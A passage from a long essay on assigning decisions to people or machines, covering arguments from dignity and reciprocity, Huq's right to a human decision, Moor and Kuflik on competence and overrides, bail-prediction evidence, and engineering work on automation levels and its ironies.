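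### Dignity and being judged by an equal

A third argument is about the relationship between the person who decides and the person who bears the result. In a 2013 report on autonomous weapons, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, reaches the same conclusion on religious grounds. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, holds that only human beings are true moral agents, and repeats Pope Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

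One obvious objection to Heyns's view is that armies already kill people without anyone thinking about them as individuals. An artillery crew may never see the people it hits, and nobody chooses who steps on a landmine. If those deaths are no less degrading than death by an autonomous weapon, dignity gives no special reason to forbid the weapon. Someone who holds Heyns's view can concede part of this and say that landmines are degrading too, and can add that a gunner could at least have held his fire. Both replies are fair, but the second works only if someone had a real chance to show mercy, and in much of modern war nobody does.

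The argument fits courts better than battlefields, because a court is meant to address the person it punishes. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that part of the value of a human judge lies in reciprocity, since the judge can answer for the judgement and others can judge her in turn. Spelled out, the argument might run like this:

1. When a court sentences someone, one member of a community condemns another on behalf of the rest.
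2. This respects the offender as an equal only if the one who condemns lives under the same law and could also face judgement.
3. A machine does not live under the law and has no liberty to lose.
4. So a sentence from a machine fails to respect the offender as an equal, even if its length is right.

This explains what is wrong with McCarthy's comparison to dogs and apes. The problem is that the vet and the dog do not answer to each other, not what the vet knows.

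The argument from reciprocity depends on judges being legally equal to the people they sentence, even if their circumstances differ. Few judges have much prospect of going to prison, and many have never been poor, but a judge who takes a bribe can be prosecuted, and she knows it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the third premise, arguing that useful military robots will sometimes err and will therefore need to be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it properly. Engineers may well build such machines, but the argument from reciprocity is about facing punishment for a crime, which is different from adjusting one's behaviour after a complaint.

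A harder objection is that a machine might leave citizens more equal to one another. If everyone who breaks the law faces the same system, so do the legislators who adopted it and the engineers who built it. Two people who committed the same crime would get the same sentence in any courtroom. With human judges, each defendant faces an equal, but defendants may not be treated equally. The argument from reciprocity gives no obvious reason why facing an equal should matter more than being treated equally.

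### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

These arguments might show that a human decision is worth having without showing that anyone has a right to one. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right. People might decide more accurately overall. The person affected might have an interest in taking part and in giving and hearing reasons. The machine's way of deciding might be defective in itself, because it offers no reasons or does not treat people as individuals. Or machine decisions might harm society more widely. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

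Two of his examples show why accuracy is an unreliable basis for keeping decisions with people. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into the result. Her case supports using a better check, or having a person catch the errors of a bad one. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions in 2018 and found such pipes at a far lower rate. Anyone who wants human decisions for the sake of accuracy therefore has a reason to give them up when the machine is more accurate.

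Huq also argues that the line between human and machine decisions is blurred. People choose the data, design the system and set its aims, so a "machine decision" includes many human ones. He thinks the dispute is better understood as being about when people take part. This correction is useful in the sentencing example, where people have made all the general choices before the defendant arrives, but no one considers his case after learning about him in particular. Weizenbaum's and Tasioulas's arguments are mostly about that late stage, so a designer's care at the early stage doesn't answer them.

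Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. He thinks this would usually deal better with worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. He limits the proposal to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which good historical data exist. This excludes many questions now resolved at trial but includes predictions for bail and sentencing. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* points out that AI has changed dramatically since 2020, and systems that can read a file and draft reasons may make Huq's limits too narrow.

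According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to human decision, though their proposals have had little public attention. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it odd that lawmakers want a human in the loop more strongly when the stakes are higher, since she sees significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. This pattern makes more sense if people think that being judged by a person matters most when the judgement is gravest than if human decisions are valuable mainly for their results.

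If the right to be judged by people exists to protect the defendant, he should presumably be able to waive it, and he might well choose the machine after seeing the error rates. A right he can't waive must protect something else, such as a community in which citizens judge one another. That could be worth protecting, but the defendant would serve extra months in prison to protect it.

### What each argument costs in the sentencing case

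Suppose that every over-long sentence in the example is six months too long. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges would then impose 60 years of undeserved imprisonment and the system would impose 35, so keeping the judges would mean 25 more years of undeserved imprisonment.

The totals don't show which people are harmed. Suppose 50 people would get too long a sentence from either the judges or the system. The system then spares 70 others whom judges would have sentenced too harshly, but it gives overly long sentences to 20 whom judges would have sentenced correctly. Supporters of either option owe an explanation to the people it alone would sentence too harshly, which means 70 people if judges decide and 20 if the system does.

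Under the permanent form of Weizenbaum's argument, the system could never be allowed to pass a sentence, and the full 25 years would be lost. That is a lot to lose for the least well-supported of the claims. Under the temporary form, the system would be barred only while it lacked wisdom. A panel of experienced judges would have found fewer of the system's sentences too long than of their colleagues', which is at least some evidence of the wisdom Weizenbaum said was missing.

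The argument from reasons counts to some extent against all 1,000 of the system's sentences, but its proponents accept that fewer mistakes can outweigh it, and the difference of twenty-five years here probably does. The argument would still rule out replacing a court's judges with a system that was cheaper but only as good as they were.

Under the argument from reciprocity, the system may not have the last word, but a judge may use its recommendation. How much is lost by accepting the argument therefore depends on how she uses the recommendation. If she ignores it, the loss is 25 years. If she always copies it, no accuracy is lost, but the defendant has faced an equal only in a limited sense. A court could also let her shorten the recommended sentence but never lengthen it. At most 70 people would then get too long a sentence, and the defendant could still ask for mercy from someone able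 to grant it. But some offenders would get too short a sentence, possibly at the expense of later victims, and sentences would again depend partly on which judge heard the case.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against concluding too quickly that the failings of human judges justify replacing them. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Langford (2020) asks critics of automated decisions to be equally careful and to weigh human failures against machine failures. That comparison is easy with the invented figures, where both kinds of failure have already been measured, but real courts have no agreed list of the prison sentences that were too long.

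The objection from the 20 people whom only the system gets wrong is the hardest to answer. If nobody could have known beforehand who they would be, then each of them had a 7% chance of too long a sentence instead of 12%, so the system was the better option for them too. But they might have something in common, such as an unusual history that the system handles badly. For defendants like them, the system would be less accurate than a person, and the court would have a reason, independent of dignity or reciprocity, to keep their cases with a person.

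## The view that competence and consequences should decide

The philosopher James Moor thought people should investigate how well a computer makes a given kind of decision before most arguments about whether that decision belongs to people or machines. In his 1979 paper, he would choose between person and machine by comparing how well each decides and what happens when people rely on it. On this view, the evidence could justify giving machines almost any kind of decision, including sentencing.

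### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor thought that people could gather evidence about a computer's ability at any intellectual task, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match human beings. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind within "the visible future", but Moor saw no strong evidence for that. Hubert Dreyfus had concluded that much further progress was extremely unlikely, partly because early projects had failed, and Moor replied that one could say the same of any young science. The evidence he had was uneven, since the program DENDRAL matched the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules but was a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

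The evidence of competence depends on the kind of decision. Under what Moor calls clear standards, anyone can judge decisions correct or incorrect, at least as a series. A single move in checkers may be hard to judge, but it is clear whether the player won the game, and a long record against varied opponents shows how good the player is. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions can't be judged this way. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so most of the evidence of whether she grades well comes from her reasons for particular grades.

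Moor's example of a computer that could pass this kind of test was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. Its record could never be entirely clear, because experts disagree about the right treatment for some infections. In a preliminary evaluation, they accepted 75% of its recommendations. But MYCIN worked from more than 200 rules, each giving some conditions and what to conclude if they held, and it could show a doctor how it had reached its advice. The doctor could then check the advice for one patient without knowing the program's record.

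This check is weaker for a language model. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice, but a language model can write a fluent defence of a decision it reached in some other way. Readers can still judge whether the defence is good, but it is a weaker guide to how the model will decide the next case, so they need a record for that.

Moor criticized credulity as much as dogmatic doubt. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer. A company might announce that its computer had decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer had only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

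### Three maxims and one prohibition

Even a competent computer might be the wrong one to decide, so Moor considered three maxims that would limit what computers do. He found something sensible in each but rejected all three as general rules.

Moor thought that if a computer could make medical decisions far better than people, saving many lives would be a powerful moral reason to let it, even if people wanted to keep making those decisions. This conflicts with the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people want to make for themselves. The maxim does fit some decisions, since a computer that chose which shoe a person puts on first each morning would make life worse, however well it chose.

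Another is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. His counterexamples are some factory work and long space flights, which can be so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of quality.

The maxim he found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He challenged it by imagining a country where computers drive the cars and far fewer people die on the roads, but the accident rate soars when people override the computers. He thought there would then be a persuasive case for not letting people override them at all.

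He accepted only one prohibition, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values or which of them take priority. His examples were promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth. People judge everything else by these goals, and by definition there are no further goals by which to judge them. He thought people would lose little by the ban because they rarely change their basic goals. This is plausible for a goal as broad as reducing suffering but much less so for priorities, which affect choices as small as a hospital's alert threshold. People disagree about whether such choices can be separated from technical ones.

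Moor also held that people who hand a decision to a computer have a duty to keep asking what the computer is good at, how this has been shown, and why, given their values, a computer should make the decision rather than a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking. The result could be dehumanising, because people might leave computers with decisions they shouldn't be making, or hold on to decisions that a computer should be making.

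### Deferring without abdicating

Arthur Kuflik, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, took up the same subject in a 1999 essay that Weckert (2007) reprints with Moor's in *Computer Ethics*. Kuflik asked when it is rational to give a computer authority and when doing so abdicates responsibility.

Kuflik compares deferring to a machine to seeing a doctor. A patient who cannot check a diagnosis may still have good reason to trust the doctor, and he doesn't give up his own judgement by deferring to her. He stays alert, though, and should leave if she is drunk or prescribes something bizarre. So deferring is rational when a reasonably informed person judges that the other party knows more, and remains ready to withdraw the authority. Giving anyone authority that nobody can review or revoke is abdication, even if they are the greatest expert available. Kuflik calls the opposite view one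 of the oldest mistakes in philosophy and traces it back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

Kuflik distinguishes overruling a computer in a particular case from reviewing it periodically, and overruling can itself take two forms. A pilot might have an unlimited right to take over from the autopilot, even because he is bored or thinks he can save 5% on fuel. Or he might have what Kuflik calls a special-contingency override, for use only in defined emergencies, such as when the plane is flying too low to clear the mountains near Los Angeles. Kuflik is wary of the unlimited right but often favours the emergency override, because a computer that is more reliable overall may still be less reliable in some situations that people can recognise. To guard against the pilot being the one who is confused, the system could require codes from two crew members.

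Kuflik allows that in rare cases people might do well to give up even the emergency override, but he thinks they can never responsibly give up periodic review and the power to end the arrangement. He argues that if they were qualified to judge the computer fit for the job, they must also be qualified to judge whether it still is. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a hospital may have staff who can test software when it buys it and have none five years later. The argument shows that the hospital ought to keep such people, but not that it will. Kuflik thought Moor's continuing duty amounted to the same view as his own, and they seem to agree on this point.

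Kuflik differs more from Moor over decisions in which competence isn't the point. He imagines a service called Gift-Perfect, which picks a birthday present that a customer's mother would like, orders it and pays for it. She gets a better present, but much of the reason for giving one is lost. Moor could reply that her son's thinking about her is one of the consequences that count. That is a good reply, but it makes consequences harder to measure, because a survey of how much mothers liked their presents would miss this one.

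### Formulas against experts

Psychologists had been gathering the kind of evidence Moor wanted since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book concerned two ways of combining the same facts about a person, which Grove and Meehl define in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. For example, to predict whether a patient will return to hospital, a psychiatrist might read the file and form an impression, while a formula might add two points for each earlier admission and subtract one for a steady job.

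Across 136 studies of many kinds of prediction, Grove and Meehl found that mechanical methods were almost always as good as human judgment or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a summary in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians were more accurate in at most 5% of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistics.

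These advantages are modest, and in more than half of the studies the formula did not outperform human judgment by much. But matching human judgment is often enough to justify using a formula, because it costs almost nothing to use and applies the same rule to every case, whenever it comes up.

A court can learn little about a formula it is considering buying from the good record of formulas in general. American courts have consulted COMPAS in over a million cases. This commercial tool uses more than 130 undisclosed variables to score defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

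### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York, the law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Bail is an unusually favourable case for Moor's approach because the decision is supposed to depend on a single prediction, and events show whether the prediction was right.

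Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) report in a working paper of the same title that the data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on part of the data to estimate each defendant's risk from age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, and tested it on other defendants. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

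In the published simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the main New York analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court. But Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. In a second set of data covering 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, the working paper estimated an 18.8% cut in crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

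The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges. When they released defendants in the order the model predicted judges would, the results were much better than the judges' own. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern, perhaps their mood or the defendant's appearance, seems on average to have made their decisions worse.

This work has to deal with a problem researchers call selective labels: the data show what a defendant did only if a judge released him. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 defendants look the same on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those, or 20%, miss court. An algorithm trained on these records will predict the same rate for the other 40, which would mean 8 more missed dates if they were released. But the judge met the defendants, and if she jailed those 40 because they had talked about leaving town, perhaps 30 of them would have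 fled. A simulation that released them would then credit the algorithm with a gain that didn't exist.

The difficulty arises in only one direction, because if the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did. Kleinberg and colleagues used these records to compare strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case depends on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from every level of predicted risk, whereas judges who ranked defendants well would have jailed the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and cut crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have cut crime by the same amount while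 jailing only an extra 6.3 points.

That comparison is the best evidence in the study because it doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released. The researchers had to estimate those outcomes for the headline figures, using released defendants with similar records, but they got broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that was missing from the data.

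A judge can also look mistaken because she has an aim that the model doesn't measure. Suppose she releases a single mother with a 30% chance of missing court and jails a man with a 20% chance. If only missed court dates count, she has made an error, but she may have thought that jailing the mother would hurt her children more than a missed hearing would hurt the court. The researchers tested for two such aims, racial equity and preventing the worst crimes, and the algorithm did better on both. But a jailing rate treats every detention as equally bad, so it leaves out the harm to the mother's children.

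New York's law gives a partial answer, since it required judges to consider only flight risk. Sentencing has no such rule, and Kleinberg and colleagues write that it would be "foolish" to claim an improvement on judges' sentences merely from predicting reoffending, because a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which their data do not measure. They did not propose letting the algorithm decide bail either, but expected courts to use it as advice that judges might not follow. Albright (2024) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that such advice does change bail decisions, possibly because it protects judges' reputations when a release goes wrong.

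### Language models as judges

Language models can now attempt a whole legal judgement, including the reasons. In *Judge AI*, the law professors Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment previously run with 31 American federal judges, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in how well the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges had shown the opposite pattern. Whether GPT-4o did better or worse than the judges depends on whether sympathy should influence a judge, and disagreements of that sort make a standard fuzzy.

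*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used a clearer standard by testing whether models picked the winning side in real cases that had split the judges. GPT-4o did so 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 was also slightly above half, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. Because the cases were close, the researchers expected even a good model to score only slightly above 50%, so these results are not as bad as they look. It is more worrying that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed 79% of the time. If a trial court and an appeal court relied on similar models, the appeal might well repeat the original mistake.

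Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. There is less evidence about newer models. The website Lawfare gave one of them questions from the oral argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Its first answer to one question included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. The model also showed weaknesses when a question contained a made-up ruling. This was an informal trial on one case, and arguing for a side is a different skill from judging.

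Posner still doubts that AI will displace judges and expects them to use it quietly, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on his 2026 lecture. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He wants a person there to argue with, and competence can't be his reason, because nobody is better than anyone else at flipping a coin.

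### When overriding costs lives

Moor's driverless cars are the hardest case for his view, because a passenger might see the car heading for a wall and be unable to stop it. His premise also needs more care, because people grab the wheel when they think a crash is coming. Crashes would therefore be common after overrides even if overriding usually helped, just as deaths are more common in ambulances than in taxis. To show that overrides cause deaths, we have to estimate what the car would have done without them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for the similar problem of telling whether people who override an algorithm add useful information or mistakes when only some outcomes are visible.

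Suppose that someone has made this estimate properly, with the following invented results for one year.

| Who may take over | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Anyone, at any time | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Passengers, in defined emergencies only | 15 | 2 | 87 |

Moor compares a ban with free overriding, and on these figures he is right that the ban is better, by 40 lives. Kuflik's emergency override is better still, but it depends on passengers recognising a real emergency. If their mistakes caused 16 deaths instead of 2, the total would be 101 and the ban would be slightly better. The only good reason left to give passengers the wheel would then be the value of controlling their own fate, and it is hard to see why other people should die for that. The ban would still apply only to passengers, and somebody would need the power to take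 the whole fleet off the road if its record got worse.

The argument works for cars, which crash often enough for people to measure a death rate, but it fails for systems whose errors are rare and enormous. On 5 October 1960, an American warning system indicated with 99.9% certainty that the Soviet Union had launched a massive missile attack. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Kuflik quotes this case, and also quotes a software engineer who found 38 million possible paths through a module of 100 lines, too many for testers to follow. With a launch system, one uncorrected mistake could outweigh every correct warning, and nobody could estimate from experience how often such mistakes would happen.

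Even for cars, the totals don't show who dies. Compared with letting passengers override the car freely, the ban saves 60 people whom a bad takeover would have killed, perhaps including some pedestrians, but 20 people die whom a good takeover would have saved. A passenger who insists on being able to take the wheel may be putting other people at risk. With bail, a mistaken detention harms the defendant, while a mistaken release may harm a victim or waste the court's time. An algorithm that left the jailing rate unchanged would still jail some people whom judges would have released. It is difficult to find out whether those people belong disproportionately to one race, because selective outcomes also hamper the measurement of discrimination, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. The records show how defendants behaved on release only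 if judges released them, so they contain the least about the groups that judges jailed most.

A court that wanted to assign decisions by competence would therefore need more than an accuracy score. It would have to compare how judges and the algorithm do on the same defendants, including defendants like those judges now jail, and count the mistakes of each separately for different groups. Before that, it would have to choose its aims and decide how much weight to give each. The New York algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter or jailing by about two-fifths, but the city could not have learned from its data which reduction to prefer.

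## How engineers divide work between people and automation

When Wiener asked in 1964 which functions belong to people and which to machines, engineers and psychologists had already been studying the question for thirteen years, because nobody can design a control room without deciding who or what will do each job. Like Moor, they mostly judge an arrangement by its results. But they divide work into much smaller pieces than "bail" or "sentencing", and they have paid more attention to how automation affects the people who still work alongside it.

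### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines might share air traffic control. It included a list of eleven statements comparing their abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people seemed better than the machines of the day at noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and with great force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

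Designers who took the list literally would break a job into functions, look up whether people or machines are better at each one, and assign it accordingly. On a hospital ward, a nurse would notice that a patient looked unwell, a machine would do the arithmetic, and a doctor would judge what to do next.

Several entries no longer hold. A deterioration model such as eCARTv5 generalises from the records of past patients to new ones, a task the list assigns to humans. De Winter and Dodou accepted in 2011 that machines had improved so much that not all eleven statements still held. The 1951 report included a caveat that nobody could foresee what machines people might build later. Fitts came to regret the list and called it "trivial and somewhat misleading".

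In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan agreed that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but thought it a mistake to compare people with machines item by item, however good the machines were. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe a human function in terms that also fit a machine. Once the description is exact enough, somebody can generally build a machine that performs the function better. Designers who keep comparing will therefore take one function after another away from people, until people have only the work that nobody has managed to describe. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite.

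Fitts had noticed the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably program a computer to perform it at least as well. A lasting human advantage would show only that psychologists did not yet fully understand how people perform that function.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of what designers do. In aircraft, robots and cars, engineers tend to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people, roughly as the list predicts. This is a fair defence of the list as a description, but designers might regularly automate the wrong things. The defence also assumes that designers should automate whatever a machine does better, which Jordan disputed.

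### Levels and stages

Fitts's list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten ways a person and a machine can share a single decision. Here is their scale applied to choosing which patient gets the last intensive care bed.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the doctor decides and acts without it |
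| 2 | Lists every patient who could have the bed |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one patient |
| 5 | Assigns the bed to that patient if the doctor approves |
| 6 | Assigns the bed unless the doctor objects within a set time |
| 7 | Assigns the bed, then always tells the doctor |
| 8 | Assigns the bed and tells the doctor only if she asks |
| 9 | Assigns the bed and itself determines whether to tell the doctor |
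| 10 | Decides and acts entirely without the doctor |

At level 5, the machine acts only if the doctor approves (she is "in the loop"). At level 6, it acts unless she vetoes the action in time (she is "on the loop"). At levels 7 to 9, it acts without giving her a veto, and the levels differ only in what she finds out afterwards.

A single number is not enough to describe a whole system, however, because different parts of the work may be automated to different degrees, as they are at Kaiser Permanente. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out.

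A designer who uses the model proposes a level for each stage and then checks the proposal in two rounds. In the first round, the designer asks how heavy people's workload is, whether they still know what is going on (engineers call this situation awareness), whether they become complacent and stop checking the automation, and whether they lose skills. If the answers are bad, the designer changes the levels and checks again. In the second round, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, and may change the levels again.

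### The four stages on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants software to handle everything from reading blood pressure to assigning intensive care beds. The software's designers might start with a lot of automation at every stage, then revise the plan like this.

| Stage | First proposal | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors record every patient's vital signs | Unchanged, but nurses check readings that look odd |
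| Analysing information | Software scores every patient's risk | Unchanged, but the screen shows which data are missing |
| Selecting a decision | Level 6: software assigns the bed unless the doctor objects within ten minutes | Level 2: software sets out the facts about both patients and recommends neither |
| Carrying out the decision | Software reserves the bed and calls the porters | Unchanged, but staff can cancel |

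The choice of patient changes most. In the first round, the designers realise that a doctor who has ten minutes to object while treating someone else will probably stop forming her own view of the two patients. After a year she may also be worse at forming one. So they lower this stage to level 4, where the software suggests a patient and the doctor assigns the bed. In the second round, they notice that the software predicts who will deteriorate, not who will benefit from intensive care, so it would keep suggesting patients who are likely to die with or without the bed. Because this error would recur and sometimes be fatal, they lower the stage again, to level 2. They might have missed the problem if they had asked only whether to automate the process.

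Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate, though only some of the questions it raises have objective answers. An experiment could measure how much less a doctor knows about her patients at level 6 than at level 4, but not how much of that knowledge the hospital should give up to save her an hour of work. Someone also has to weigh false alarms against missed patients before the designers can say which errors are worse.

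The model has no stage for setting the alert threshold or for the hospital's later review of its rules. Both affect what happens at every stage, but they are assumed to be already settled. The model does not specify whether an engineer, the manufacturer, the hospital's medical committee or the public should settle them.

Regulators sometimes fill part of this gap with a rule. A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires the user to be in control of a system and the automation to be subservient, because the user is responsible for the task. This may be a good rule, but it is based on a view about responsibility and could not have been derived from data on workload or reliability.

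### The work left over

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. A designer may think the human operator is unreliable and try to remove her, but she still has to do whatever the designer could not think how to automate. Usually she has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

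Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. In studies of industrial plants, experienced operators changed the output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost this skill. She also takes over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

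The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, and may have only seconds to learn it if she suddenly has to take over from a machine. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments on attention showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some employers made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

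A more serious problem, according to Bainbridge, is that an operator has no good way to tell which of a computer's decisions are wrong if the company installed it because it decides better than she does. She can only ask whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Kuflik's periodic review avoids some of the difficulty, because a reviewer can compare many past decisions with their outcomes, but it comes too late for a patient whose case is open now. Since Bainbridge wrote, researchers have tested in experiments how often people follow a machine that is wrong.

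Suppose a doctor used to assign 200 hospital beds a year, and software now assigns 190 of them and refers the ten most unusual cases to her. Those ten were always the hardest, and she no longer sees the ordinary cases that taught her what normally happens to such patients. If the hospital measures only her decisions, it will probably find that she has become worse at her job.

Bainbridge suggested several remedies, most of which reduce the savings from automation. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient. Machines should also fail obviously, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault so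 well that nobody notices it until it is beyond control.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to help. Bainbridge thought a plant where this could happen needed a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Wiener had reached a similar conclusion about machines that finish acting before their owners can react. Bainbridge also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators would get the least practice.

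Fitts's report had anticipated much of this. According to de Winter and Dodou, it urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked for Bainbridge's ironies in later case studies and found that they persisted despite faster and more reliable technology. The cases had all been published or reported, so they can't show how common the problem is.

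### Normal days and bad days

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to compare how people and machines performed together in routine conditions and when the automation failed. They counted a system as more automated if the machine took on later stages of the work or did more within a stage. Johnson (2025) summarises the result as a trade-off: more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well from failures.

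The value of the trade depends on how often the automation fails and how bad the resulting errors are. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 decisions and the automation fails in 20 of them (all figures here are invented). With a little automation, staff make errors in 3% of routine cases and 10% of failures, or about 31 errors in all. With a lot of automation, they make errors in 1% of routine cases and 50% of failures, or about 20 in all. But if an error during a failure is ten times as bad as a routine one, perhaps because staff discover it later, the weighted totals are about 49 for a little automation and 110 for a lot, so less automation is better.

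If the trade-off is general, it also makes one of the FAA's rules hard to follow. The standard allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, situation awareness or performance. According to Johnson's summary, a change that improves routine performance will often reduce awareness, so a designer who took the rule literally would have to reject much useful automation.

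Researchers disagree about how well these findings apply outside the laboratory. Drawing on twenty years of studies in realistic simulators of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that models of this kind were of little use in predicting how people and automation performed. They want researchers to study the problems of real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial tasks. Wickens (2017), who helped develop the four stages, replied to another critic in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of the criticisms. For now, the trade-off is a good reason to test what happens on a particular ward when the software fails, but not a reliable way to predict how many patients would die.

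### Whether a function can be swapped

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the whole practice of allocating functions. They thought it relied on a "substitution myth", the belief that designers can replace a person with a machine at one function without changing the rest of the work. In their view, using a computer's strengths gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than simply removing a human weakness.

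The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty illustrates their point. A satellite receiver calculated the ship's position. In June 1995 its antenna cable came loose, and the receiver began to estimate the position from the ship's speed and heading. The officers trusted the display for more than a day, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, many miles from where they thought they were. The officers no longer had to calculate the position themselves, but they now had to check that the receiver still had a signal, and the design gave them little help with that.

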